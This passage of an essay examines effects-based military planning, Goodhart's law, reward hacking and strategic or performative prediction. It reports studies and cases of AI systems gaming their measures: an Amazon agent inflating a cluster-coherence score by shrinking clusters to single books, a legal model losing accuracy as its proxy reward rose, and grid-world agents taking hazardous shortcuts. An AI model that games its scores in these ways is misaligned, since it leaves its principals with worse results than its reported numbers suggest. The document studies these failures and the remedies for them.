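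Clearer language would answer much of this criticism without changing the causal reasoning. Centralisation is harder to separate from the modelling, because if a plan depends on dozens of linked effects across a country, only headquarters can see all the links. A captain who departs from the plan to seize an opportunity may unknowingly break a link, so headquarters has a reason to forbid such departures.

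### Where the critics accept the method

Mattis accepted the method for closed systems such as power grids and railways. He also credited it with making planners examine the outcomes they wanted and the possible consequences of their actions, and with taking assessment beyond counting damage. He therefore approved of keeping both the analysis of key nodes for targeting and regular checks on progress towards objectives.

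Van Riper praised Warden and Deptula for asking how to disable a whole system, such as a missile battery, without destroying every launcher. He objected when others extended the method from tightly connected machinery to economies and social groups. The critics' argument therefore barely applies to the plan to shut down the radars around Baghdad by cutting their power.

In the four-link chain, the critics would accept a calculation of whether the strikes will disable the substations, but they would distrust any figure for how residents and leaders will behave. The intermediate link, whether the city stays dark, is easy to calculate for the first few days and becomes less predictable as the government finds generators.

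### The proponents' replies

Two Air Force colonels, P. Mason Carpenter and William Andrews, answered Mattis. Small Wars Journal's *And the EBO beat (debate) goes on* (2008) printed part of their reply beside Van Riper's attack on EBO. The colonels argued that Joint Forces Command had made a valuable idea unusable by promising unattainable predictability and tying it to rigid computer modelling. They agreed with Mattis that this version was flawed, but proposed separating EBO from operational net assessment and system-of-systems analysis so that the failure of one would not discredit the others.

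They also showed that the Air Force had already accepted much of the criticism. In its 2007 doctrine, the Air Force described war as a clash of complex adaptive systems, told planners to always try to account for the enemy's response, and admitted that cause and effect are often hard to trace. Jeffrey Hukill, a retired Air Force officer who had taught doctrine, made the same case at greater length in *Maligned and misunderstood* (Armed Forces Journal, 2009). According to Hukill, the original proponents of EBO never claimed that they could know everything about the enemy or predict everything. He called these beliefs "urban legends" and blamed Joint Forces Command for spreading them.

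Hukill quotes official manuals to show what EBO originally meant, but he also says that Air Force doctrine didn't explain the concept well until 2004, and joint manuals didn't until 2006. Manuals that recent can't show what advocates believed in the early 1990s, though they do show that by 2008 a planner could follow official doctrine without believing in perfect prediction. *Improvisation Won't Do It* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2008) reports that even Deptula conceded that some people had distorted EBO and made it needlessly complex.

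A commenter quoted by Small Wars Journal complained that this kind of defence could excuse anything, because supporters credited successes to EBO and dismissed failures as EBO "poorly done". The complaint is fair unless supporters say in advance what would count as doing EBO properly. Carpenter and Andrews partly did this by naming the practices they rejected, but they also called EBO "combat proven" on the evidence of the Gulf and Kosovo wars, whose lessons the critics dispute.

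The proponents' best reply concerned mission orders, which Mattis wanted to return to. A mission order states the purpose and the task and leaves the method to the subordinate. Carpenter and Andrews answered that such an order is essentially EBO at the tactical level, and Hukill quoted an Army manual that also described mission orders as focusing on the effects to achieve. Van Riper's own example supports their reply. He imagined a commander whose task is to seize a bridge and whose purpose is to stop the enemy from moving south. Whoever wrote that order assumed that holding the bridge would stop the enemy, which is a claim about cause and effect.

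But in Van Riper's example, the commander who knows the purpose can also watch for a nearby ford or barges. The order lets someone close to the enemy correct the causal claim as soon as it proves wrong. So the two sides disagree more about who may change the causal reasoning, and how quickly, than about whether to use it.

Colonels Carpenter and Andrews claimed that EBO suited mission orders. A reader of Small Wars Journal found this hard to accept from the Air Force, which wanted to control every aircraft in a theatre through a central tasking order. The colonels denied that EBO caused centralisation. They wrote that commanders in every service were pulling decisions upwards because modern communications made it easy and because they feared the consequences of a subordinate's mistake.

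Airmen also accused Mattis of neglecting strategy. He had summed up three decades of fighting experience as "improvise, improvise, improvise", and Air & Space Forces Magazine quoted retired general Charles Link as saying that Mattis seemed to prefer forming his intent in a "strategic vacuum". The airmen had a point, because commanders who can't predict what will follow a victory have all the more reason to ask beforehand what they want to follow it and what that would require.

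Rivalry between the services made the dispute more bitter. Correll argues that supporters of ground forces saw EBO as a threat to their budgets and dominance. The airmen had budgets to protect too. Correll also notes that Mattis had opposed EBO before taking over Joint Forces Command. The rivalry and his earlier opposition may help explain why Mattis banned the terms outright instead of correcting them, but they don't weaken his argument about prediction.

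### Does unpredictability count against all planning?

Unpredictability does the most damage to long chains because errors about each link compound. Suppose planners believe that each link in a plan has a 0.8 chance of holding, when the real figure is 0.6. With one link, they expect success 80% of the time and get it 60% of the time. With four links, they expect 41% and get 13%. With six, as in Churchill's plan for the Dardanelles, they expect 26% and get 5%.

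An opponent's adaptation also does more damage to plans that nobody revises. Suppose the planners could instead have guaranteed the leaders' safety in return for talks, with a 20% chance of success. They chose the bombing because they expected it to work 23% of the time, but the government adapts and the actual chance is only 3%. If the planners check whether the city has stayed dark and switch to the guarantee when it hasn't, their overall chance rises to about 18%. This recovers most of what they lost by failing to predict the government's response, since offering the guarantee from the start would have given them a 20% chance.

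This works only if the planners check the second link in the causal chain rather than settle for success at the first, if they have another option, and if the bombing has not made the leaders too angry to trust a guarantee. A staff that has publicly promised that the blackout will bring victory may also refuse to accept that power has been restored.

Davis reached a similar conclusion in 2001. He recommended planning for adaptation and monitoring closely during an operation, because even the best analysis would leave substantial uncertainty. He wanted analysts to explore a wide range of assumptions before an operation and report the most likely, best and worst cases instead of a single estimate. For the campaign against the grid, they could report a chance of talks between 0.03 and 0.23, depending on how the government responds. A commander who saw that range would probably ask for another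 option before the first strike.

Air Force doctrine now includes a rule of this kind. Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran* explains that the doctrine still ties military efforts to objectives by cause and effect, but also treats objectives as changeable and calls for realignment when they no longer fit the situation. The critics' argument therefore defeats any plan in which planners treat a forecast of human behaviour as settled and keep acting on it after the enemy has responded, but it doesn't defeat planning from effects in general.

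### The same argument about AI planning tools

Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, applies the critics' case to AI. Gallitelli, a major in the Italian Army, examines COA-GPT, an experimental system from the U.S. Army's research laboratory. "COA" stands for course of action, the military term for one possible plan. A commander's staff describes the mission to the system in text and images, and a language model with access to military doctrine proposes a plan within seconds. The staff can ask for changes. Once they approve the plan, the system runs it in a simulation and scores the result.

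The main score rises by 10 when the plan eliminates an enemy force or seizes key terrain, and falls by 10 when a friendly unit is lost or retreats. The system also counts casualties on both sides. A plan that destroys five enemy units and loses one of its own scores 40. A plan that captures one bridge, surrounds the enemy and persuades it to withdraw without a fight might score only 10. Gallitelli compares this scoring with the American use of body counts in Vietnam, and notes that the system does not measure the will of the enemy or the population, or long-term consequences.

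Gallitelli's more fundamental criticism is that COA-GPT works in a closed world, where the exact position of every unit is known and every action has a clear, measurable result. That world has no friction, Clausewitz's term for the accidents, errors and confusion that make simple things difficult in war. Gallitelli recalls that Tolstoy thought chess a misleading picture of war, because a chess player sees the whole board and the rules never change. A system that tests its plans in a closed world may find plans that work perfectly there but fail outside it. A related problem in machine learning is overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones.

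A stronger language model would not fix this by itself, because the simulation and the score would still reward the wrong plans. More data on past wars would not be enough either. Gallitelli argues that forecasts based on experience can't show when an enemy will do something unconventional, and cites Ukraine's fierce resistance to the Russian invasion in 2022. The example also limits Smith's claim that institutions fall back on familiar responses, since a government facing invasion may have no familiar response that works.

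Gallitelli does not want armies to give up such tools. A human staff can take hours or days to develop courses of action, and usually has time to compare two or three. COA-GPT can produce dozens in moments, so a staff could replace a failing plan almost as soon as it noticed the problem. That speed is a good answer to the critics when the failure shows quickly, as when the lights come back on in the city. It helps much less when a cabinet has secretly decided to hold out, because the staff may not find out for weeks, and until then the software would produce new plans from the same mistaken assumption.

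## The case that the measures are at fault

COA-GPT's scoring can rate a bloody battle above a peaceful withdrawal, so it would favour the wrong plans even against an enemy that never adapted. Many economists and AI researchers likewise argue that drift requires only an imperfect proxy and enough optimisation pressure, which is how hard an agent searches for actions that raise its measured score.

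Economists call the idea Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once officials used them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits Marilyn Strathern with the better-known wording, that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. This happens for several reasons, which that wording leaves out.

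### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial failures.

A regressional failure happens because the highest scores owe something to luck or error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest applicant is probably not the best one, because height leaves out much of what makes a good player. If the score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed around zero, then

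expected quality = score × (variance of quality) ÷ (variance of quality + variance of error).

With equal variances, a player who scores 4 has an expected quality of 2, and one who scores 8 has an expected quality of 4. The gap between score and expected quality doubles, but the harder search still finds a better player.

In an extremal failure, the search leaves the range in which the proxy worked. Near the ground, wind speed rises with height, so a builder can use height as a proxy for wind when choosing where to put a turbine. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this relationship changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere. A builder who kept going higher would eventually rely on a rule that no longer held.

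A causal failure comes from the agent's own intervention. Someone who builds many windmills in a windy valley may slow the wind enough to make even perfect earlier readings useless. An air force could make a related mistake. Suppose its analysts notice that governments often negotiate soon after their capitals lose power. If a collapsing economy caused both the blackouts and the talks, bombing the substations would cause a blackout but not the economic collapse that led to the talks.

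The standard example of an adversarial failure is a story, possibly untrue, about colonial India. The British authorities paid a reward for dead cobras, some people bred cobras to collect it, and the country ended up with more cobras than before.

Only the adversarial variant requires another actor, so the others can occur in a fixed environment, where nobody reacts to the agent. Regressional and extremal failures can occur when an agent picks the option with the highest score, and a causal failure can result from the agent's own actions alone.

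An imperfect proxy is not always harmful, though. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simple example of a score that is always too high by the same amount. It still ranks every option correctly, so an agent can maximise it safely. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), normally distributed errors produce only a weak form of Goodhart's law. But if very large errors are more common than very large differences in the real goal, the top scores come mostly from those errors, and among those scores, a higher one can go with a worse result.

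### Paying for one task out of several

Even a perfectly accurate measure can cause drift if it covers only part of the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, modelled agents with several tasks. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), who apply the result to AI agents in *Alignment by Socialization*, summarise it as showing that strong incentives for one measurable activity can divert effort from other valuable ones. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model also explains why an employer might pay a fixed wage despite having a good, objective measure of output and workers who respond strongly to bonuses.

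Suppose a worker divides ten units of effort between measured work, m, and unmeasured work, u. The value to the employer is √m × √u, so neither kind of work is worth anything without the other.

| Measured work | Unmeasured work | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 7 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 4 | 4.9 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.0 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

When the worker shifts from an even split to measured work alone, the measured result doubles from 5 to 10, but the value falls from 5 to 0. If the worker would have split the effort evenly on a fixed wage, the employer is better off paying no bonus.

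Most of the loss comes late. Moving the first unit of effort away from the even split lowers the value by 0.1, and moving the last lowers it by 3. An employer who introduced a bonus and checked the value soon afterwards could easily conclude that the bonus was harmless. If a worker had been neglecting the measured work, the bonus would help at first, since value rises with m until m reaches 5. The result also depends on each kind of work making the other more valuable. If the value were m + u, shifting effort would not change it.

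*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) reports a similar problem with agents that buy stock for a business. The developers first trained them on one part of the job, reordering onions, and scored each morning's decision separately. The scores rose, but the value of the business over the full 90 days fell, and the gains did not carry over to other stores. The scores did not account for the delivery trucks and working capital that onions shared with other products, or for the effect of one morning's order on spoilage and markdowns the next. Early versions ordered so aggressively that up to 306 cases were turned away at the storage dock in a quarter.

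### When a proxy is safe

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when an agent can raise a proxy without any risk to the objective. They define reward hacking as what happens when optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. Their formal test compares policies, which are rules for choosing actions. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

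J(proxy, π) < J(proxy, π′) and J(true, π) > J(true, π′),

where J is the total reward that a policy earns on average. In other words, switching from π to π′ would improve the score and make the real result worse. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. If the robot follows a fixed list of rooms, a proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it ignores the kitchen.

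Random choices remove that safety. Suppose one robot cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic as well. On average, the first robot scores 1 point on the proxy and the second scores 0.5, but the owner values the first robot's work at 1 point and the second's at 1.5.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. If an agent can choose among all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. Limiting the agent to policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy does not remove the problem. But if the list of policies is finite, there is nearly always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward and still gives some guidance. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*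 (2026) corrects the condition for this second result to exclude sets of policies that differ along only a single line.

The theorem does not show that a hackable proxy will lead to hacking. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. By their test, a reward for washing dishes is hackable if some policy would leave the dishes dirty but solve climate change, even though a robot is unlikely to find that policy while learning to wash dishes. They conclude that developers must limit either the policies available to an agent or how hard it optimises.

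*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a less strict definition proposed by Laidlaw and colleagues. It covers only proxies that are reasonably correlated with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. Planners of the campaign against the grid would ask whether darkening as much of the city as possible leaves a settlement further away than their usual way of fighting would. This is closer to what a commander needs to know than whether any misleading pair of plans exists.

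### Over-optimisation curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how soon a proxy fails in practice. Developers often train language models against a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on its preferences to serve as proxies.

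In one set of experiments, they generated n answers to each prompt, picked the one with the highest proxy score, and looked up its true score from the large model. As n grew, the true score rose, peaked and then fell. It followed the formula

true score = d(α − βd).

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at d = α ÷ 2β, and at twice that distance all the improvement is gone. Gao and colleagues worked out the formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then confirmed it with up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, described by a slightly different formula, d(α − β log d).

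The simplest regressional failure can't explain the fall. If the errors are normally distributed, searching harder improves the true result less than the score suggests, but never makes it worse. Gao and colleagues inferred that the errors had some other distribution or that another kind of failure also contributed.

They also found that larger proxies and more training data gave better true scores. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured the effect of data by training proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recording the best true score each reached before over-optimisation set in. The best gain in true score grew with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. This formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation when the comparisons had no errors, and about 95% when a third of them were wrong.

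Growth of this kind is very slow. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by about 40%, and raising it by the same proportion again would take more than 60 billion. More data does move the peak, but no developer could afford enough to keep moving it. Both studies used a model's preferences in place of people's, so the exact curves for human judgement may differ.

The decline can also begin almost at once. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained for 476 steps on legal reasoning. Between steps 15 and 45, its proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while its accuracy on 84 separate questions fell from 50% to 33%. On a larger set of 320 questions, the trained model got 141 wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and corrected only 4 earlier mistakes. Meanwhile, its answers grew by an average of 86 words and used more citations and legal jargon, which made them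 look more like a lawyer's work.

Developers can over-optimise prompts as well as models. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites an experiment by Wahi in which a changed prompt raised a score for the quality of a model's stated reasons from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had copied the expected vocabulary but was no more precise at identifying defects.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) put language models in small grid worlds where a visible reward differed from a hidden measure of what the designers wanted. In one world the models took a shortcut through a hazardous area, and GPT-5-mini earned 28 points of visible reward but only 13 on the hidden measure. Training smaller models on the visible reward widened the gap.

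Part of the gap could have arisen because the prompts did not state the goal. Çağatan and Zhao tested this in a boat-racing world, where the best possible hidden score was about 45. Telling one model to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9 to 22, so a clearer instruction helped a good deal but did not remove the failure. Another model reached 48 without being told.

### A book catalogue that scored well

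*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems surprising their developers. In many of them, the system did what the task literally said but missed its purpose. Such a collection can't show how common the problem is. A twelve-week project at Amazon is more informative because the engineers recorded their failed experiments as well as their successes.

In *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026) let AI agents run machine learning experiments for the company's book recommendations. One agent worked on a system that sorts millions of books into a hierarchy of broad clusters divided into narrower ones. The agent changed the system's settings and design, ran the experiment and kept changes that raised a coherence score. The score was the average similarity of books within a cluster, weighted 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the top three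 levels.

The agent found that it could raise coherence just by enlarging the codebook, the set of codes used to label clusters. More codes made the clusters smaller, and smaller clusters are less likely to contain books that differ. But at the deeper levels the clusters shrank to single books, which made the hierarchy unusable because a customer who reached one would have nothing else to browse.

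The engineers then restricted the number of levels and added measures of genre purity and cluster size. In 15 runs and more than 150 experiments, the agent never met the targets for coherence, genre purity and cluster size at the same time. The engineers concluded that the goals conflicted and designed a step outside the model to deal with the problem.

Coherence rose from 0.348 in the engineers' hand-tuned version to 0.735 in the best run. That run came after the restrictions, so much of the improvement may be real. The engineers had not yet checked whether higher coherence helped customers find more books they wanted.

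The project is a useful baseline for drift without an adaptive opponent. The books stayed where the agent put them, and the agent could not alter the program that calculated its score. Drift required only a measure that left out cluster size and enough attempts for the agent to discover the omission.

### Whether better measures cure the problem

If bad measures cause drift, better ones should reduce it, and sometimes they do. *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live* (2026) describes attempts to improve the software around an agent in ALFWorld, a simulated household. A program there checks exactly whether the agent has completed its task, so the measure matches the objective and the improvements could not have come from fooling a lenient judge.

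Few tasks can be checked so completely. For open-ended work, developers often give a judge model a rubric, which is a list of things a good answer should contain. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this method on medical and scientific questions. Weak judges gave credit for points that an answer only partly made, and the trained models exploited this more and more. Stronger judges reduced the problem, but they couldn't make up for rubrics that left out important ways for an answer to be bad. With those rubrics, strong judges rated the trained model above the original, while judges without a rubric rated the original higher.

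Even if developers can't fix a measure, they may be able to notice when it starts to fail. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a second, stronger judge grades the same answers every 20 training steps. Either judge may be too generous, but a constant bias can't make one judge's scores fall while the other's rise. In the campaign against the grid, the staff could similarly compare the spread of the blackout with the government's contact with mediators, even though neither is a good measure of willingness to negotiate.

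Better measures are therefore a remedy where somebody can check the objective itself, but only a partial one elsewhere. An air force that wants a settlement, for example, has no equivalent of the ALFWorld checker to confirm success before the other government signs. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) considers some forms of the problem unavoidable.

### Why a measure that worked last month fails today

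Timing is harder for this account to explain. In a fixed environment, the same actions should produce the same score and the same real result from one month to the next.

One answer is that the agent is optimising harder. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens during training. At first, high scores go with good answers. Further training pushes the model towards answers that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where the score becomes unreliable. Similarly, in the earlier example of the worker, a rising score goes with better results up to five units of measured work and with worse results after that, although the measure and the job stay the same.

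The agent may also have changed its surroundings, as the windmill builder did. But neither answer covers a shop whose pricing agent has stopped learning and follows the same rules every day. Suppose that its discounts brought in new customers and higher profits in May, but just as many customers and no extra profit in June. Perhaps a competitor matched the discounts, or regular customers learned to wait for them. The number of customers would be a bad proxy for profit in June, but that would not explain why it had been a good one in May. To explain the change, the shop needs an account of how people change their behaviour in response to a rule.

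Developers can sometimes separate these causes by running last month's agent again. If it produces the old score and the old result, the newer agent has probably pushed the measure too far. If it produces the old score but a worse result, the environment has changed. An air force can rarely make this comparison, because after a month of blackouts a cabinet has had time to buy generators.

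## The case for modelling how others will respond

If a shop's discounts raised profits in May but not in June, the manager can't plan July from the old sales figures, but can still ask why customers changed. If regular customers now wait for discounts, the manager can estimate how long they will wait and what a rarer discount would bring in. On this view, planners can account for adaptation, which critics of effects-based operations (EBO) tend to consider hopeless, and should not treat it as merely a flaw in the measure. They should predict how other people will behave once a plan is in force, and choose the plan that does best after those people have responded.

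### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas gave the classic statement of the problem in 1976. Governments forecast the effects of new policies with equations fitted to past data. Lucas objected that the data reflected how people had behaved under the old policies, so a relation estimated under one policy might not hold under another.

In the 1950s and 1960s, unemployment in several countries tended to be low when inflation was high. A government might have concluded that it could create jobs by letting prices rise faster. But suppose employers hire more people after an unexpected rise in prices because each mistakes the rise for stronger demand for its own product. Once they expect prices to rise every year, they stop making that mistake, and the higher inflation no longer creates jobs.

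Lucas wanted economists to model what people want, what they know and what they give up when they choose, because these may stay the same when a policy changes. In the story of the Indian cobra bounty, an official who had compared the reward for a dead cobra with the cost of raising one could have foreseen that people would breed cobras to collect it.

### Strategic classification

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt and colleagues, 2015) applies similar reasoning to software that sorts people into classes, such as good and bad credit risks. It describes a game between a jury, which publishes a rule, and a contestant, who can spend effort or money to change what the jury measures. The jury wants to classify contestants by what they were like before they changed anything. Because it moves first, it should choose the rule that will work best after contestants have made their best response.

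Suppose a bank wants to lend to everyone whose true credit score is at least 60. A loan is worth £200 to each applicant. Applicants can raise their scores without becoming more reliable, perhaps by opening accounts they don't need, at a cost of £10 a point, so each will buy up to 20 points. If the bank announces a pass mark of 60, everyone with a true score of 40 or more will get a loan. The bank can lend to only the people it wants by announcing a pass mark of 80, because only applicants with a true score of at least 60 will find that mark worth reaching.

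However, a reliable applicant with a true score of 70 must now spend £100 to look like an 80. If members of a poorer group must pay £20 a point, an applicant from that group with the same true score must spend £200, and one with a true score of 65 will give up. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) finds more generally that rules that resist gaming widen the gap between what disadvantaged and advantaged people have to spend.

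The bank's calculation was easy because one number described each applicant. Hardt and colleagues showed that with general costs, even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. They found a nearly optimal method for a simpler class of costs, but *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) calls their condition strong and somewhat unrealistic.

### Performative prediction

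Even when nobody games the rule, a bank can change the behaviour it is trying to predict. If it expects a customer to default, it charges more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative, because deploying a model changes the data on which its developers will later judge it.

Perdomo and colleagues assume that each model, once in use, produces a particular pattern of data, and that similar models produce similar patterns. They do not need to know what people want or what their choices require them to give up, so their theory includes strategic classification as a special case.

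Developers usually cope with such changes by retraining. They collect data on how people behave under the current model, fit a new model to those data, deploy it and repeat. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles on a single model if

ε < γ ÷ β.

All three terms describe how strongly one thing changes with another. The loss is the penalty for a wrong prediction, and the parameters are the numbers that define a model.

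- ε, the sensitivity, limits how far the data move when the parameters change by one unit.
- γ, the strong convexity, is the least curvature of the loss. A larger γ means that the loss rises more steeply as the parameters move away from the best fit.
- β, the smoothness, limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the parameters or the data change.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ ÷ γ. If this figure is below 1, developers who start from different models will end up with the same one. If it is 1 or more, retraining may never settle on a single model.

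Suppose that 10% of a bank's borrowers would default if it predicted no defaults and charged its lowest interest rate. Each percentage point in the prediction leads the bank to raise interest enough to add s points to the real default rate. The bank then adopts the latest real rate as its next estimate, so

next estimate = 10 + s × current estimate.

| Round | Estimate if s = 0.5 | Estimate if s = 1.2 |
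|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 22 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 36.4 |
| 4 | 18.8 | 53.7 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 74.4 |

With s = 0.5, the estimate settles at 20, because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. With s = 1.2, each increase is 1.2 times as large as the one before, so the estimate keeps growing until the bank stops lending. If the loss is the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, γ and β both equal 2 and ε equals s, so the general condition becomes s < 1.

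Retraining can also make predictions swing back and forth. If an app predicts a traffic jam on a bridge, drivers avoid the bridge and it stays clear. After retraining, the app predicts a clear bridge, and the drivers return.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, simulated such swings in a case they chose to show how much harm manipulation can do. An ordinary rule had a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and 4,198 once people responded to it. Retraining reduced the error in use to 1,491, but the next retraining raised it to 4,215, and the error was still swinging after 1,000 rounds. In every round they report, the new rule's error on its training data was below 2, so a developer who looked only at those data would have thought the problem was solved. A rule designed to anticipate people's responses had an error of about 7 both in training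 and in use.

### Why a stable point need not be a good one

When the bank's estimate settles at 20%, its predictions are accurate, so retraining doesn't change them. But half of the defaults happen because of the interest the bank charges. If it kept its lowest rate, only 10% of borrowers would default. The bank can't tell from the accuracy of its predictions whether it would make more or less money that way.

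Perdomo and colleagues therefore distinguish a stable model from an optimal one. A stable model fits the data it produces better than any other model would, while an optimal model has the lowest loss after accounting for how each model changes the data. Even the optimal model may be bad for the people it describes. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives the example of a student who studies less after hearing a prediction of failure.

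Suppose half the students in a school are weak and half are strong. If teachers predict a 50% chance of passing for everyone, 30% of the weak students pass and 70% of the strong ones do. Each ten-point rise or fall in a prediction moves the real pass rate two points in the same direction. The predictions for the two groups are always equally far from 50%. Perdomo and colleagues' formulas for a biased coin then give the following results.

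| Prediction for weak students | Their real pass rate | Average squared error for all students |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 0.250 |
| 25% (stable) | 25% | 0.188 |
| 17% (optimal) | 23% | 0.183 |

The stable prediction comes true. The optimal prediction is too pessimistic, but it has a slightly lower error because it makes each student's result more certain. It is also the worst of the three for the weak students. Predicting responses can protect planners from surprises, but a school that wants more students to pass still has the wrong objective if it chooses the model with the lowest error.

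When people respond only weakly to a model, the difference between a stable model, which retraining no longer changes, and an optimal one hardly matters. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the distance between the two is at most 2Lε ÷ γ, where L limits how quickly the loss changes with the data, ε limits how much the data shift when the model changes, and γ measures how strongly convex the loss is. When people respond more strongly, retraining can settle on a very bad model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* describes a case in which it converges on the model with the highest loss.

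### The Kenyan field experiment

Phone lenders in Kenya score applicants by how they use their phones, and some borrowers have learned to exploit this. Björkegren and colleagues cite a swindler who used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rules and took $30,000 in a day. The researchers wanted to know whether a rule that anticipated manipulation would work better on real people.

Financial regulations prevented the researchers from offering loans, so they built an app that recorded how people used their phones and paid them when their usage looked like that of a particular kind of person, such as a high earner. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi.

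In the first weeks, payments did not depend on behaviour, so the app could record how each person normally used the phone. To measure how easily people could change single behaviours, the researchers then offered randomly chosen rewards for each one. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an extra US cent per text message led people to send about 25 more messages a week. An extra cent for each person they called during working hours led them to call only 0.5 more people.

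In the final stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, to people it classified as high-earning, intelligent or active on their phones. The researchers randomly assigned participants an ordinary or a robust rule, and either explained the rule or kept it hidden. High earners tended to send fewer texts, so the ordinary rule for income deducted about 0.4 cents per text. Because people can easily send fewer texts, the robust rule cut the deduction to about 0.1 cents and relied mainly on outgoing calls.

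The researchers compared each payment with the one they would have made if they had known the person's real income, intelligence or activity.

| | Ordinary rules | Robust rules |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden from participants | $4.00 | $3.80 |
| Explained to participants | $4.93 | $4.31 |

When participants knew the rule, the robust rules had 13% lower error than the ordinary ones. In the 2025 version of the analysis, explaining the rules made the ordinary ones 23% less accurate (standard error 5.9 percentage points) and the robust ones 9.3% less accurate (standard error 4.2 percentage points).

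This is good evidence that anticipating manipulation helps, but two of the three predictions were already weak. The simple rules explained about 2% of the variation in income and less than 1% of the variation in intelligence, compared with 62% for phone activity, when tested on people whose data had not been used to fit the rules. The comparison of the rules that were explained to participants also used only 468 weekly observations. For income alone, the robust rule reduced the error from $3.87 to $3.66.

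### Causal models of games

A causal game is a diagram that, unlike an influence net, also represents what each side wants. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) explains that these diagrams have decision nodes, where players choose, and utility nodes, which record what they gain or lose. Analysts usually solve the game by finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice.

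Suppose a government whose capital has lost power faces these costs, in invented units.

| Attacker's plan | Open talks | Hold out in the dark | Hold out with generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackout alone | 8 | 10 | 5 |
| Blackout and a guarantee of the leaders' safety | 4 | 10 | 5 |

A planner who forgets that the government can buy generators will expect the blackout alone to bring talks, since talks harm the government less (8) than sitting in the dark (10). Once generators are included, the planner will expect the government to buy them and hold out. Adding the guarantee makes talks the government's least harmful option. In an influence net, experts would have to guess how likely the government was to choose each response, but here the planners can work out its choice from the harm each option does.

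Vonk's doctoral thesis at Leiden University, *From inference to influence* (2026), applies causal games to security problems. In a related study, *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams to Hybrid Threat Modeling*, Vonk, Kononova and colleagues (2026) consider a state that fears a cyberattack on its power grids and ports. The state can share intelligence with allies, strengthen cyber defences across society, attack the adversary's networks, restrict the adversary's access to its market, threaten retaliation, or do nothing. The researchers took estimates of costs and effects from the literature, had seven analysts, most of them junior, adjust them, and generated 1,000 scenarios.

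In one version of the model, the attacker had a fixed probability of attacking after each measure, and market restrictions were most often the defender's best choice. In the other version, the attacker chose the option with the highest payoff. The defender then shared intelligence in 712 scenarios and restricted its market in only 110, and the attacker attacked in 19. Because the defender knew how the attacker would decide, it could pick the cheapest measure that made an attack unprofitable.

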